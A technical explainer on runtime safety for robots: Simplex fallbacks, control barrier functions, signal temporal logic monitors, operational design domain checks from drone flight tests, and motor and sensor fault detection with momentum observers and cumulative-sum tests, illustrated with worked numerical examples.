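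The calculation is harder for a robot that turns. Its reachable set has a curved shape, which software usually encloses in a simpler one. Each enclosure includes some states that the robot can't reach, and the next step of the calculation starts from the whole enclosure, so the excess grows (the wrapping effect). Tighter enclosures take longer to compute, perhaps longer than the time between two commands to the robot.

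In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) do the heavy computation in advance. Their wheeled robot has a top speed of 1.5 m/s and must stay within 1 m of its planned path, as it would when delivering parcels along a pavement. The trusted controller is a simple path-following rule.

1. At design time, software divides the possible bends of the path into narrow ranges of curvature. For each range, it computes where the trusted controller could take the robot from a whole block of starting positions and headings.
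2. It keeps the block if every resulting route stays within 1 m of the path and ends in a small region where the controller provably converges on the path. Otherwise it splits the block and tries again, down to a minimum size.
3. While the robot drives, the switching logic predicts the state to which the advanced controller's next command would lead. It then looks up whether that state is in a kept block for every curvature on the stretch ahead.
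4. If it isn't, the trusted controller takes over.

The logic considers only the stretch of path ahead, so a robot on a straight path is allowed to be in a state from which it couldn't recover in a tight bend. The robot has two versions of the path-following rule, and the logic accepts a command if the robot could recover from it using at least one of them.

In tests on the physical robot, the advanced controller was a neural network trained to imitate demonstrations. Jäger and colleagues report that the architecture kept the robot safe from injected faults and from the network's errors. A decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than a tenth of the time between commands.

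Looking one command ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the safety analysis. Real robots have dynamics that those equations omit, so the team used a more realistic simulator to find how far ahead the logic had to look, then checked the result on the robot. The proof covers only the equations, so the margin for the omitted dynamics rests on these experiments.

### Control barrier functions

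A control barrier function adjusts the advanced controller's commands instead of switching to another controller. The designer chooses a function *h* that is positive inside the recoverable set and zero on its boundary. For the delivery robot, again leaving out the reaction time, this is

*h = d − v²/(2a)*,

which is the distance to spare if the robot braked fully now. The barrier condition is

*dh/dt ≥ −γh*,

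where *γ* is a positive constant. The robot may use up its spare distance, but ever more slowly as less of it remains. If *u* is the commanded acceleration, then *d* changes at the rate −*v* and *v* at the rate *u*, so *dh/dt = −v − vu/a*. Solving the condition for *u* gives

*u ≤ −a + aγh/v*.

At 2 m/s on a dry floor, with *γ* = 1 per second, the limits on acceleration are as follows.

| Distance to the edge | Spare distance *h* | Highest permitted acceleration |
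|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 4 m | 2 m/s² |
| 3 m | 2 m | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 m | −1 m/s² |
| 1 m | 0 | −2 m/s² (full braking) |

A safety filter lets through any command that meets the condition and replaces any other command with the nearest one that does. For a robot with many joints, finding the nearest permitted command is a small optimisation problem. To allow for the reaction time, the designer can calculate *h* for the robot's predicted position when the command takes effect. A larger *γ* makes the filter intervene later and more abruptly. With *γ* = 4, the robot could still accelerate until it was 1.5 m from the edge.

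How well the filter works depends on the chosen function. *CBF-RL* (2025) keeps a humanoid away from obstacles with a function of distance alone, which assumes the robot can change its velocity instantly. With the same simplification and *γ* = 1, the filter would cap the delivery robot's speed at 2 m/s when it is 2 m from the edge and lower the cap as it approached. To follow the falling cap from 2 m/s, the robot would have to brake at 2 m/s², which it can do on the dry floor but not on the wet one.

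*ContactRL* (2025) limits an arm's kinetic energy instead. With an effective mass of 0.93 kg and an energy limit of 0.30 J, the tool can move at up to 0.8 m/s. The paper argues that this also bounds the contact force, but the force depends on how far the surface gives way. Absorbing 0.30 J takes an average force of 60 N over 5 mm and 300 N over 1 mm.

### How the methods compare

These methods overlap, since a Simplex system can use reachable sets to decide when to switch. The table compares three common ways to use them.

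| | Simplex with a precomputed set | Reachable sets computed during operation | Control barrier function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation while running | low | high, possibly too slow for a small computer | moderate, but hard to bound for some kinds of robot |
| Conservatism | high if the precomputed set is small | lower, because only the current situation counts, but grows with the time predicted | depends on *h* and *γ* |
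| Model needed | the robot under its trusted controller | the robot and the range of its uncertainties | how the robot responds to each command |

All three need an accurate model. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, regards this as the main bottleneck for methods with formal guarantees. *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (2026) uses a barrier filter to stop a simulated humanoid from crossing its legs. Adding the filter to a policy trained without regard to safety reduced the measure of violations from 1.0 to 0.23. With the filter on, the measure reached zero only for a policy that had also trained with a safety reward. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) designs the filter to tolerate a mismatch between model and robot, and tests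 it on a real humanoid with 33 joints.

### Choosing the fallback

The right fallback depends on what the robot is doing and what still works.

| Fallback | Example | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | a wheeled base in an aisle | brakes, grip and a place where it blocks nobody |
| Slow down | a base whose scanner sees less far than usual | enough sensing for the lower speed |
| Retreat | an arm lifting off a trapped hand | free space to move into |
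| Hold position | an arm with a box overhead | power or mechanical brakes |
| Land | a drone with a low battery | enough charge and clear ground |

Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out in *Physical AI Safety* that stopping a physical action midway can create new risks. For example, an arm that freezes while pouring hot liquid keeps pouring. He recommends tests in which the robot's permission to act is withdrawn at random moments and its behaviour is compared with an approved plan.

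A robot may need several fallbacks. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) simulated two small wheeled robots, each with three monitors. If both robots were heading for the same place, one waited. A robot skipped any destination outside the permitted area and drove to its charging station when its battery ran low. Two monitors can raise an alarm at once, so the programmers ranked collisions first, the permitted area second and the battery last. Under that ranking, a robot with a nearly empty battery would keep waiting for the other to move. Programmers can manage to work out such combinations by hand for three monitors, but it gets harder with each one added.

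Auto GCAS on the F-16 uses a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, and this one matches what pilots learn in training.

Sometimes no fallback can prevent a breach, for instance when the robot discovers the wet floor too late. The filter in *FAITH* (2026) then tries to minimize the predicted peak harm. This seems sensible, but the filter is learned and has no formal guarantee. Its tests on a real Unitree G1 humanoid were demonstrations and reported no safety statistics.

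### Robots that have to balance

A walking humanoid falls when its power is cut, because its motors must constantly correct its balance. If a 60 kg robot's centre of mass drops by 0.6 m, the fall releases about 350 J, more than a thousand times the energy limit in *ContactRL*. An emergency stop therefore has to keep the motors running while the robot moves into a stable stance.

In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict whether such a stop would succeed from the robot's current state. They recorded a G1's states as it picked an object from a conveyor cart, carried it away and put it down. They then replayed those states in a simulator and triggered the stop there. They labelled a state unsafe if the simulated robot fell or hit something before reaching its upright stance.

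On five new recordings from the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the unsafe states but wrongly flagged 30.0% of the safe ones. The labels for this test also came from the simulator, so the figures don't show how often the real robot would fall.

Most of the unsafe states occurred while the robot was picking up or putting down the object. The legs typically stayed still, but the upper body hit something on its way to the stopping posture because the stopping controller did not account for the surroundings. A low score from the network is therefore a poor reason to stop immediately, and finishing the grasp first might be safer.

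The network also missed more unsafe states when the simulated floor friction was higher than usual. It recognised 74.7% of them, compared with 88.8% under default conditions. Higher friction can make a humanoid tip over its own feet when it stops abruptly, although it helps a wheeled robot brake.

ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that can fall when their power is cut, including two-legged, four-legged and other balancing robots. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the project won approval in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries, with publication planned for around May 2028.

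### The cost of frequent interventions

With all these methods, a robot that keeps handing over to its fallback gets less work done, and the interventions can themselves be dangerous. The drone in *SOTER* took 40% longer with its trusted controller available. A robot near the boundary of its recoverable set may switch to its fallback and back many times a second (chattering), which wears out its motors and could shake a load loose.

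The usual remedy for chattering is to set a stricter condition for resuming normal control than for continuing it. For example, the delivery robot might brake when it has no spare distance but resume normal driving only when it has half a metre to spare. Desai and colleagues' inner region has this effect, and Jäger and colleagues also hand back control only once the robot is well inside a safe region.

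Barrier functions are a more disputed remedy for chatter. Hobbs and colleagues write that the functions' smooth adjustments eliminate it, while Jäger and colleagues list chattering as a drawback. Both can be right, because even a smooth filter reacts to sensor noise. In the braking example at 2 m/s, a 5 cm error in the measured distance changes the permitted acceleration by 0.05 m/s² when *γ* is 1, but by 1 m/s² when *γ* is 20.

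Some filters keep a robot from completing its task because they consider only what it must avoid. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot had to jump a 25 cm gap. Across 1,000 simulated attempts per filter, a filter that only avoided failure rarely let the robot complete the jump. A filter that also required the robot to reach the far side and stay safe after landing succeeded significantly more often, and a physical robot repeated the jump.

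Another remedy is to intervene as late as possible. For Auto GCAS, researchers asked pilots to fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They decided from the results that an intervention was not a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. Hobbs and colleagues describe this order as critical to the system's acceptance. In a study of how Auto GCAS was developed and deployed, one pilot said a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

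A monitor can wait until the last moment only if it has an accurate model and a dependable fallback, as the F-16 did. On an unfamiliar floor, a robot's monitor has to intervene earlier, so it will stop the robot needlessly more often. A humanoid reaching over a cart could hit the cart each time this happens.

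## How are written operating conditions and behaviour rules checked while the robot runs?

A monitor can directly check a limit such as "at most 1.2 m/s". Safety manuals also contain sentences such as "The robot slows down when people are near", and an engineer has to decide exactly what such a sentence means before a monitor can check it.

| Choice | Possible decision |
|---|---|
| Signals | distance from the robot's edge to the nearest person, and speed of the base |
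| Units | metres and metres per second |
| Limits | 3 m and 0.5 m/s |
| Time bound | 1 s to slow down |
| Missing data | no distance reading for 0.2 s counts as a breach |

An example of a behaviour rule is "whenever a person is within 3 m, speed falls to 0.5 m/s or less within 1 s". *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026), from Amazon Robotics, proposes a similar rule for a warehouse robot, limiting its speed to 1.0 m/s within 2 m of a person and 0.5 m/s within 1 m.

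Operating conditions are harder to monitor when the robot's log measures the same quantity differently. Torens, Gupta and colleagues, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*, wrote software that turns a drone's operating conditions into monitor rules. The drone had to fly 20 to 50 m above the ground, but its log recorded altitude in millimetres above sea level. If the ground is 180 m above sea level, a permitted height of 20 m appears in the log as 200,000, far above an unconverted limit of 50. An engineer also had to match each condition to a log entry by hand.

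How a monitor handles missing data can decide whether a broken sensor raises an alarm. If the monitor replaced missing speed readings with zero, a robot with a broken speed sensor would always seem to obey its speed limit. In *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues treat missing data as a breach. Their aircraft receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast and must revalidate them every ten seconds. The monitor counts the messages in each ten-second window and raises an alarm if there are none.

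Another of their examples appears to mistranslate the written requirement, which is that the error in another aircraft's bearing must not exceed 0.8° at long range. In the printed rule, the check is true when the error exceeds 0.8, and the alarm sounds when the check is false, so it would sound for accurate bearings but not for bad ones. This may only be a slip in the printed example, and replaying one good and one bad recording would reveal the mistake.

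### Signal temporal logic and robustness

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about how measured quantities change over time. With distance *d* and speed *v*, the rule about people becomes

□ (*d* ≤ 3 → ◇[0, 1] *v* ≤ 0.5),

where □ means "at every moment", → means "if … then", and ◇[0, 1] means "at some moment within the next second". Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, use a rule of the same form as their running example.

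STL also gives each rule a robustness value, the margin by which the rule holds. A negative value means a breach, and a small positive value means the robot came close to one. The margin of a simple comparison is the difference between the reading and the limit. An "if … then" rule holds if its condition is false or its consequence is true, so its margin is the larger of those two margins. The monitor takes the largest margin in the time window for ◇ and the smallest for □.

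At time *t*, the margin of the example rule is therefore the larger of *d*(*t*) − 3 and the highest value of 0.5 − *v* over the next second. Here is the margin for four samples taken 0.5 s apart.

| Time | Distance | Speed | *d* − 3 | 0.5 − *v* | Margin of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.4 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 s | 2.8 m | 0.9 m/s | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1.0 s | 2.6 m | 0.6 m/s | −0.4 | −0.1 | at least 0.1 |
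| 1.5 s | 2.5 m | 0.4 m/s | −0.5 | 0.1 | at least 0.1 |

At the second sample, the person is inside the 3 m limit, so the rule holds only if the base slows down in time. Over the next second, its speed is 0.9, 0.6 and then 0.4 m/s. The last value is below the speed limit by a margin of 0.1 m/s, but the monitor can't calculate this margin until 1 s after the sample.

In the meantime, the monitor can compute the range of margins that are still possible, which Deshmukh and colleagues express as an interval. If the base's speed always lies between 0 and 1.2 m/s, the interval for the second sample is −0.2 to 0.5 at first and −0.1 to 0.5 half a second later. After another half second it shrinks to the single value 0.1. The monitor can give a verdict as soon as the whole interval lies on one side of zero.

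The monitor can sometimes raise the alarm before the deadline by taking the brakes into account. Braking at 1.5 m/s², the base needs 0.27 s to slow from 0.9 to 0.5 m/s. If it is still moving at 0.9 m/s with 0.2 s left, a breach is certain.

These margins can't sensibly be ranked because they have different units. The 0.4 in the first row is in metres and the 0.1 in the second is in metres per second. In centimetres, the 0.4 would become 40 while the 0.1 stayed the same. Changing the units doesn't change a margin's sign, so the monitor still detects every breach. One solution to the ranking problem is to divide each difference by the typical error of its sensor. With errors of 0.1 m and 0.05 m/s, the first two margins become 4 and 2.

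The monitor can also miss violations between samples. If the distance shrank at a constant rate, the person crossed the 3 m line after 0.33 s, so the true deadline was 1.33 s. A base that stayed at 0.6 m/s until 1.35 s and then braked to 0.4 m/s would have broken the rule but produced the same four samples.

The rule also has a loophole because it requires only one slow moment in each second. A base can drive at 1.2 m/s beside a person and still comply if it briefly slows to 0.5 m/s often enough. A better version might be "if a person has been within 3 m for the whole of the last second, the speed is now at most 0.5 m/s". The monitor can check this immediately because it depends only on past and current readings. But a person who briefly steps beyond 3 m restarts the one-second count, so the engineer might keep treating people as near until they are 3.3 m away.

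### Which rules can a monitor decide?

While the robot is running, the monitor has only the part of each signal received so far. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes monitors with three verdicts for this situation: true, false and unknown. How long a verdict stays unknown depends on the rule.

| Rule | When is a breach certain? | When is compliance certain? |
|---|---|---|
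| The speed never exceeds 1.2 m/s | at the first reading above 1.2 m/s | only when the robot is switched off |
| The speed falls to 0.5 m/s within 1 s of a person's approach | after 1 s at the latest | as soon as the robot is slow enough |
| The robot eventually returns to its charger | never | on its return |
| The robot would have stopped if somebody had stepped out | never | never |

The third rule needs a deadline. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) gives an example for a drone's remote control, in which a control computer that loses its connection to the main controller must switch to the secondary one within 200 ms. The fourth rule is about something that didn't happen, so no recording of the robot's behaviour can show whether it holds. Engineers have to test such situations or calculate the outcome with a model, for example using reachable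 sets.

### Generating monitors from rules

Engineers can program a monitor by hand or use one of several tools that generate it from the written rules. RTLola is a language for writing rules about streams of data. Its input streams carry sensor readings, its output streams carry values calculated from them, and its triggers define when to raise an alarm. For example, a rule might average the altitude over the last minute, once per second, and raise an alarm if the average exceeds 300 m. Before the robot starts, the software checks the rules for circular definitions and calculates how much memory they need. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (2025) works through a complete RTLola example for a drone that has to avoid other aircraft, and notes that the concepts also apply to similar tools.

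Copilot, another tool of this kind, generates monitors in C that run in constant memory and constant time, so engineers can plan for both on a small computer.

Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which programs exchange messages on named channels. Tools such as ROSMonitoring check these messages, usually without requiring changes to the robot's controller. However, the monitor often shares a computer with the controller, so an overload can delay both. Late execution of this kind caused the simulated drone crashes reported in *SOTER*.

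A separate chip avoids that problem. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) compiled three sets of rules for an unmanned helicopter at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) into circuits on a configurable chip. Each set needed less than 600 bytes of memory and at most 156 mW when idle and 2.1 W at peak load. They compare this with a Raspberry Pi 4B, a small general-purpose computer, which uses 2.7 W when idle and 6.4 W at peak. The monitor detected all twelve crossings of a virtual fence in a replay of a recorded flight, but it had not yet been tested in the air.

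Deshmukh and colleagues report that their STL monitor adds less than 1% overhead. They measured this against long computer simulations, so the figure doesn't show how much of a robot's processor the monitor would use.

A 2024 study by Baumeister and colleagues brought monitors closer to practical use, on aircraft from the German manufacturer Volocopter. The team first tested its rules on recordings with and without violations. It then connected the monitors to simulations, to the aircraft's real hardware and finally to a cargo drone in flight, though not every monitor went through all the stages. Changing the rules after the first stage would have invalidated the earlier tests, so the team kept them fixed and put the code for each new connection in a separate layer. In the test flight, the monitor reported to the remote pilot's ground station and did not intervene.

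### Breaking an ODD into measurable conditions

An ODD, the written set of conditions engineers designed a system for, needs the same kind of translation. The first three conditions below are from the warehouse robot's envelope, and the last is from Negri's ODD for Amazon's robots.

| Written condition | Measurable condition | Source of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| 200 to 1,000 lux | reading between 220 and 900 lux | light meter |
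| Aisles 1 to 6 | position inside a shape on the map | laser scanner and floor markers |
| Level floor | tilt below 2° | tilt sensor |
| At most 40 robots per zone | number of robots logged in to the zone | fleet server |

The light limits allow for a 10% meter error, since a true 200 lux could read as 220 and a true 1,000 lux as 900. The meter should also be separate from the robot's camera. Many cameras lengthen their exposure in the dark, so the image can look normal while the aisle gets darker.

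The robot needs some warning before it reaches a limit. Torens, Gupta and colleagues set warning levels at 25 m and 45 m for the drone that had to stay between 20 and 50 m. A drone climbing at 2 m/s then has 2.5 s between the warning and the limit. Hysteresis, which makes the condition for resuming stricter than the one for stopping, is also useful because it prevents chattering. The warehouse robot might stop at 220 lux but start again only after the light has stayed above 260 lux for five seconds.

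A persistence rule keeps single bad readings from causing an alarm. In the helicopter study, the monitor warned of poor satellite reception only if more than 12 readings within five seconds came from fewer than nine satellites. If there are five readings a second, the warning comes at least 2.4 s after the first bad reading. This delay may be acceptable for a slow decline in reception but is far too long when a person steps in front of a robot.

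### The German Aerospace Center's flight tests

In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) used a drone to represent an air taxi approaching its landing site. A neural network searched the camera images for people, represented by mannequins. The network's ODD was

- 20 to 50 m above the ground
- 0 to 10 m/s
- a camera angle within 10° of vertical
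- a position inside virtual fences around the test area.

The team chose these limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. The upper limit of 50 m therefore reflects how far the evidence extends, not a height at which the network suddenly fails. On some of the twelve flights, the team deliberately left the ODD, for example by flying at 80 m or tilting the camera by 45°.

A safety switch classed the network's output as trustworthy only when neither the ODD monitor nor a separate image monitor had raised an alarm. The network was more accurate on images from inside the ODD, which supports the choice of limits. But the monitors weren't connected to the autopilot, so the tests don't show whether a drone could have responded to an alarm safely. Torens and colleagues also didn't run the monitors on independent hardware, which certification would require.

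Checking each condition against its own limit can miss dangerous combinations. At 10 m/s, the ground moves across the image two and a half times as fast at a height of 20 m as at 50 m, so the risk of blur is higher even though both flights are inside the ODD. EASA's definition of an ODD allows the permitted range of one condition to depend on another. Conditions can also conflict. A multicopter tilts by about 10° to brake at 1.7 m/s², so if its camera is fixed, braking harder to stay inside a fence could tilt the camera beyond its permitted angle.

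### Conditions no sensor measures

Some conditions have no sensor of their own. Torens, Gupta and colleagues give cloudiness and the difference between cobblestones and concrete as examples. They conclude that if a missing or failed sensor leaves a condition unknown, the robot can't safely use the learned component. This rule is cautious but could keep a robot idle most of the time, so engineers look for indirect evidence.

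In the flight tests, virtual fences kept the drone over the airfield, where the team could assume a plain background, and away from trees, streets and houses, which would have made the images harder to process. Torens and Gupta (2025) give operation between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m. as an example of an explicit condition. This condition is easy to check with a clock, but the time of day is not a reliable measure of light, because a thunderstorm at noon can be darker than a clear evening.

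A wet floor is harder to infer. A robot can detect one by measuring how well it brakes, but only once it brakes on the wet patch. Gentle test braking doesn't help much, because a floor with enough grip for braking at 0.5 m/s² may not have enough for the 1.5 m/s² needed in an emergency. A leak sensor or a cleaner's report could be used to close the aisle in the robot's map, but someone has to install the sensor or send the report. Assuming poor grip everywhere is probably the most reliable approach. If a wet floor halves the braking, the warehouse robot needs the same 0.9 m/s speed cap as it did with worn brakes.

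A simple brightness check can miss glare. The image monitor in the flight tests averaged the brightness of all pixels on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 0.45 and glare turns 5% of the picture white, the average rises only to about 0.48, although the white patch could hide a person. A monitor could instead count overexposed pixels in the part of the image that shows the robot's path. Outdoors, it could also use the time and the robot's heading to predict when the camera will face a low sun, and slow the robot down beforehand.

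A child can enter an area approved for trained adults without breaking any measurable rule. The robot can slow down at 3 m with a comfortable margin even though the assessment assumed people who know how it moves. Negri's ODD, for example, lists the people present as pickers, maintenance staff and supervisors. A height check would confuse a crouching picker with a child and a tall twelve-year-old with an adult. A better check might count the people the sensors detect and the staff badges in the area, and stop the robots if there are more people than badges. This would also catch adult visitors, but it would miss a child whom the sensors don't detect or who carries a parent's badge, so a locked door is a better safeguard than either check.

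### Can an ODD ever be complete?

Written operating conditions can't cover everything that matters, and Baumeister and colleagues (2020) call it impossible to foresee every situation an autonomous aircraft might meet. EASA's guidance relies on the operational design domain (ODD), but *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that developers get no further guidance on how to define one.

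Negri describes a scenario in which the colour temperature of a warehouse's lighting shifts from 4,000 to 5,500 kelvin, for instance because of new lamps, and the accuracy of the robot's perception falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. His operational design domain (ODD) specifies the light level (1,000 to 10,000 lux) and the lamp types (fluorescent and LED) but not the colour temperature, so a light meter would not detect the problem.

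An ODD monitor is still useful despite this objection, though it is not enough on its own. A monitor that checks altitude prevents the drone from relying on its network at 80 m, even if the list of conditions is incomplete. Operators can also add conditions after incidents, as they could with the colour of the lamps, but only for problems that somebody has noticed.

Another option is to learn part of the boundary from data. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* trains monitors to predict from observable signals whether a system is about to leave its ODD. Such a monitor could detect combinations of signals that no engineer would write down, but it still works only if the problem affects the signals it observes. A light meter that reports only lux does not register a change in colour. The camera images do, so comparing them with the training images might reveal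 the new lamps even if nobody had listed colour as a condition.

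## How are faults in motors, sensors and software detected?

Besides suitable surroundings, a safety envelope assumes a healthy robot. Faults differ in where they arise and in how they develop.

| Part | Sudden | Gradual | Intermittent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuator | a motor winding burns out | a brake lining wears thin | a loose plug cuts a motor's power on bumps |
| Sensor | an encoder cable snaps | a force sensor's zero point drifts | a camera drops out when its cable bends |
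| Computing | a program crashes | memory fills up and slows every program | two programs occasionally block each other |
| Communication | a network cable comes out | delays grow as more robots join the network | the radio signal fades behind a steel shelf |

Sudden faults leave little time to react, while gradual faults leave more time but can stay hidden in normal variation for months. An intermittent fault has often disappeared by the time a technician arrives, so the robot should save the sensor readings from just before and after each alarm.

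De Luca's lecture slides *Detection and isolation of robot actuation faults (and collisions)* distinguish three tasks. Suppose the warehouse robot's arm sags while lifting a box. Detection establishes that something is wrong, isolation locates the fault in the elbow motor, and identification determines that this motor delivers only 70% of the commanded torque. Isolation matters for choosing a fallback, because the robot's base has to slow down with its motors if the brake is faulty and with its brake if a motor is faulty.

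### Direct checks

Many faults show up in simple checks that need no model of the robot. The limits in these examples are illustrative.

| Check | Example of an alarm |
|---|---|
| Range | a motor temperature of −40 °C in a heated warehouse, which suggests a broken wire |
| Rate of change | a position that jumps 0.5 m in 10 ms, which would mean a speed of 50 m/s |
| Timestamp | a camera image more than 0.2 s old |
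| Heartbeat | no "alive" message from the navigation program for 0.3 s, although it should send one every 0.1 s |
| Watchdog | a program that fails to reset a separate hardware timer within 50 ms |
| Comparison | wheels that report 1.0 m/s while the laser scanner shows the walls standing still |
| Memory self-test | a memory cell that returns a different value from the one just written to it |

Whether these checks work depends on how the software implements them. A timestamp has to record when the camera took the image. If the software instead stamps each message when sending it, a frozen camera's old image keeps getting a new time. A watchdog can fail similarly if a background routine resets its timer, because that routine may keep running after the main program has hung.

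A robot that receives old images acts on where things used to be. *Alpha* (2026), which injects faults into simulated robot arms, treats sensor lag as a separate fault class. The requested delays were about 0.6, 1.0 and 1.5 s, but the simulator's stored history was too short, so all the runs had the same position error of 2.5 cm. The runs therefore provide little evidence of how longer delays affect the arm.

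A range check accepts wrong values that fall within the expected range. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a software module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. A reading of 20 is plausible in either unit.

Comparing two sensors can show that they disagree, but not which one is faulty. A third sensor allows a majority vote, and a model of the robot's motion can sometimes replace that third sensor. *A Machine Learning Framework for Fault Detection, Isolation, and Severity Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier drone system that used only two inertial sensors and checked them with a particle filter, which estimates the drone's motion from many weighted guesses.

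Some parts need a deliberate test because the robot rarely uses them. The robot can test the brake on an arm joint by applying it at standstill and pushing against it with the motor, for instance with 120% of the torque that the heaviest load would exert. If the joint turns, the brake has failed. Passing this test shows that the brake can hold a load, but not that it can stop a moving arm within the required distance.

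### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's dangerous failure rate that its tests detect:

*diagnostic coverage = rate of detected dangerous failures / rate of all dangerous failures*.

If a component fails dangerously once in a million hours and its tests have 90% coverage, an undetected dangerous failure occurs once in ten million hours. The thousand-robot fleet described earlier, which would have five dangerous failures a year, would then have one undetected failure every two years on average. ISO 13849 classifies coverage as low from 60% to just under 90%, medium from 90% to just under 99%, and high at 99% or above.

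The percentage weights each kind of failure by how often it happens. Suppose a brake can fail dangerously in ten ways, and one of them accounts for 40% of the dangerous failures. A test that detects only the other nine has a coverage of 60%.

Coverage doesn't measure how long a fault is present before a test. If the robot tests its brake once a day, a fault that starts at a random time is present for 12 hours on average before the next test, and the brake may have to stop the arm during that time. A detected fault is still dangerous if the robot keeps moving.

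### Residuals from a model of the robot

A residual is the difference between what a sensor reports and what a model of the healthy robot predicts. For example, suppose an arm joint has inertia *I* = 0.5 kg·m² and must overcome a gravity torque of 10 Nm. Ignoring friction, it needs 0.5 × 4 + 10 = 12 Nm to accelerate at 4 rad/s². If the motor current corresponds to 15 Nm, the residual is 3 Nm, so something is resisting the joint with that much torque.

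That calculation needs the joint's acceleration, which most robots don't measure. Software could calculate speed from the encoder's position readings and then acceleration from speed, but each step magnifies errors. With a thousand readings a second, an error of 0.0001 rad in the latest one shifts the calculated acceleration by 100 rad/s², and therefore the torque by 50 Nm.

The generalized-momentum observer avoids this problem. For the single joint, momentum is inertia times speed, so the software has to calculate only one change. The observer adds up the effects of all known torques to predict the joint's momentum. Any difference between the predicted and actual momentum must come from a torque missing from that sum.

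For a whole arm, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017), in *Robot Collisions*, define the momentum as *p = M(q)·q̇*, where *q* stands for the joint positions, *q̇* for their speeds and *M* for the arm's inertia in that posture. The residual is

*r(t) = K [ p(t) − p(0) − ∫₀ᵗ (τₘ − β + r) ds ]*,

where *τₘ* is the motor torque, *β* collects gravity and the effects of the joints' motion on each other, and *K* sets how fast the observer reacts. If the model is exact, the residual obeys

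*dr/dt = K (τₑₓₜ − r)*,

where *τₑₓₜ* is the unexpected torque. Each joint's residual therefore approaches the unexpected torque on that joint, with a time constant of 1/*K*. The table applies this to a sudden unexpected torque of 10 Nm on the example joint, with an alarm threshold of 4 Nm. The last column gives the false torque that the encoder error of 0.0001 rad would produce.

| *K* | Time until the alarm | False torque from one bad reading |
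|---|---|---|
| 25 per second | 20 ms | 1.25 Nm |
| 75 per second | 7 ms | 3.75 Nm |
| 500 per second | 1 ms | 25 Nm |

Haddadin and colleagues faced the same trade-off. In their simulation of an arm hitting a person's head, *K* had to be at least 500 per second for the residual to rise almost immediately. On their real arm, noise, model errors and delays limited *K* to between 25 and 75 per second.

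### Collisions and weak motors

In one experiment in *Robot Collisions*, a person blocked the fourth link of a moving seven-joint arm by hand. The residuals of joints 2 and 4 crossed their thresholds, and the arm stopped in about 200 ms. The residuals also showed where the contact was. A force on one link can't produce torque in the joints further out, so the outermost joint whose residual crosses its threshold identifies the link that was touched.

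Haddadin and colleagues also drove an arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 m/s. The alarm came 5 ms after the impact, but the contact lasted only about 10 ms. The arm could not have started to stop in time to soften most of the blow, so the observer is more useful for keeping the arm from continuing to push.

A simpler observer tracks the arm's energy instead of its momentum. It can't detect somebody leaning on a stationary arm, because a force transfers no energy to an arm that isn't moving. In the same study, when a force built up against a resting arm, the observer didn't detect it until the arm moved again.

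The momentum equation also works for detecting motor faults, since a motor that delivers too little torque has the same effect as an outside force opposing it. In De Luca's simulation of a two-joint arm, both motors failed for several seconds. The joint positions did not clearly show the failures, but the residuals reproduced the missing torque.

Smaller faults are harder to separate from noise. When De Luca cut one motor's power by 10% in an experiment on a real two-link robot, he had to wait until the residual had stayed above its threshold for 20 ms before declaring a fault. A two-joint arm also has only two such residuals, which can't distinguish between four possible faults (two in the motors and two in a force sensor) if several occur at once. De Luca shows that extra logic can tell which fault occurred if only one occurs at a time.

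### Single readings and cumulative sums

A small, persistent fault can stay mostly below any threshold high enough to prevent false alarms from noise. Suppose the noise in a joint's residual has a standard deviation of 1 Nm, and a worn bearing adds 1.5 Nm to the residual. If the alarm threshold is 4 Nm, only about 0.6% of readings exceed it, so the monitor needs 161 readings on average to detect the fault.

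A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) instead adds up small excesses. After each reading *x*, it calculates

*S = max(0, previous S + x − k)*,

and raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* makes the sum fall back towards zero when there is only noise. With *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5, the fault raises the sum by 1 per reading on average, so the alarm comes after about five readings. In this example, the fault begins at the second reading:

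| Reading | Residual | Residual − 0.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 Nm | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.9 Nm | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.8 Nm | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 2.6 Nm | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 1.2 Nm | 0.7 | 4.5 |
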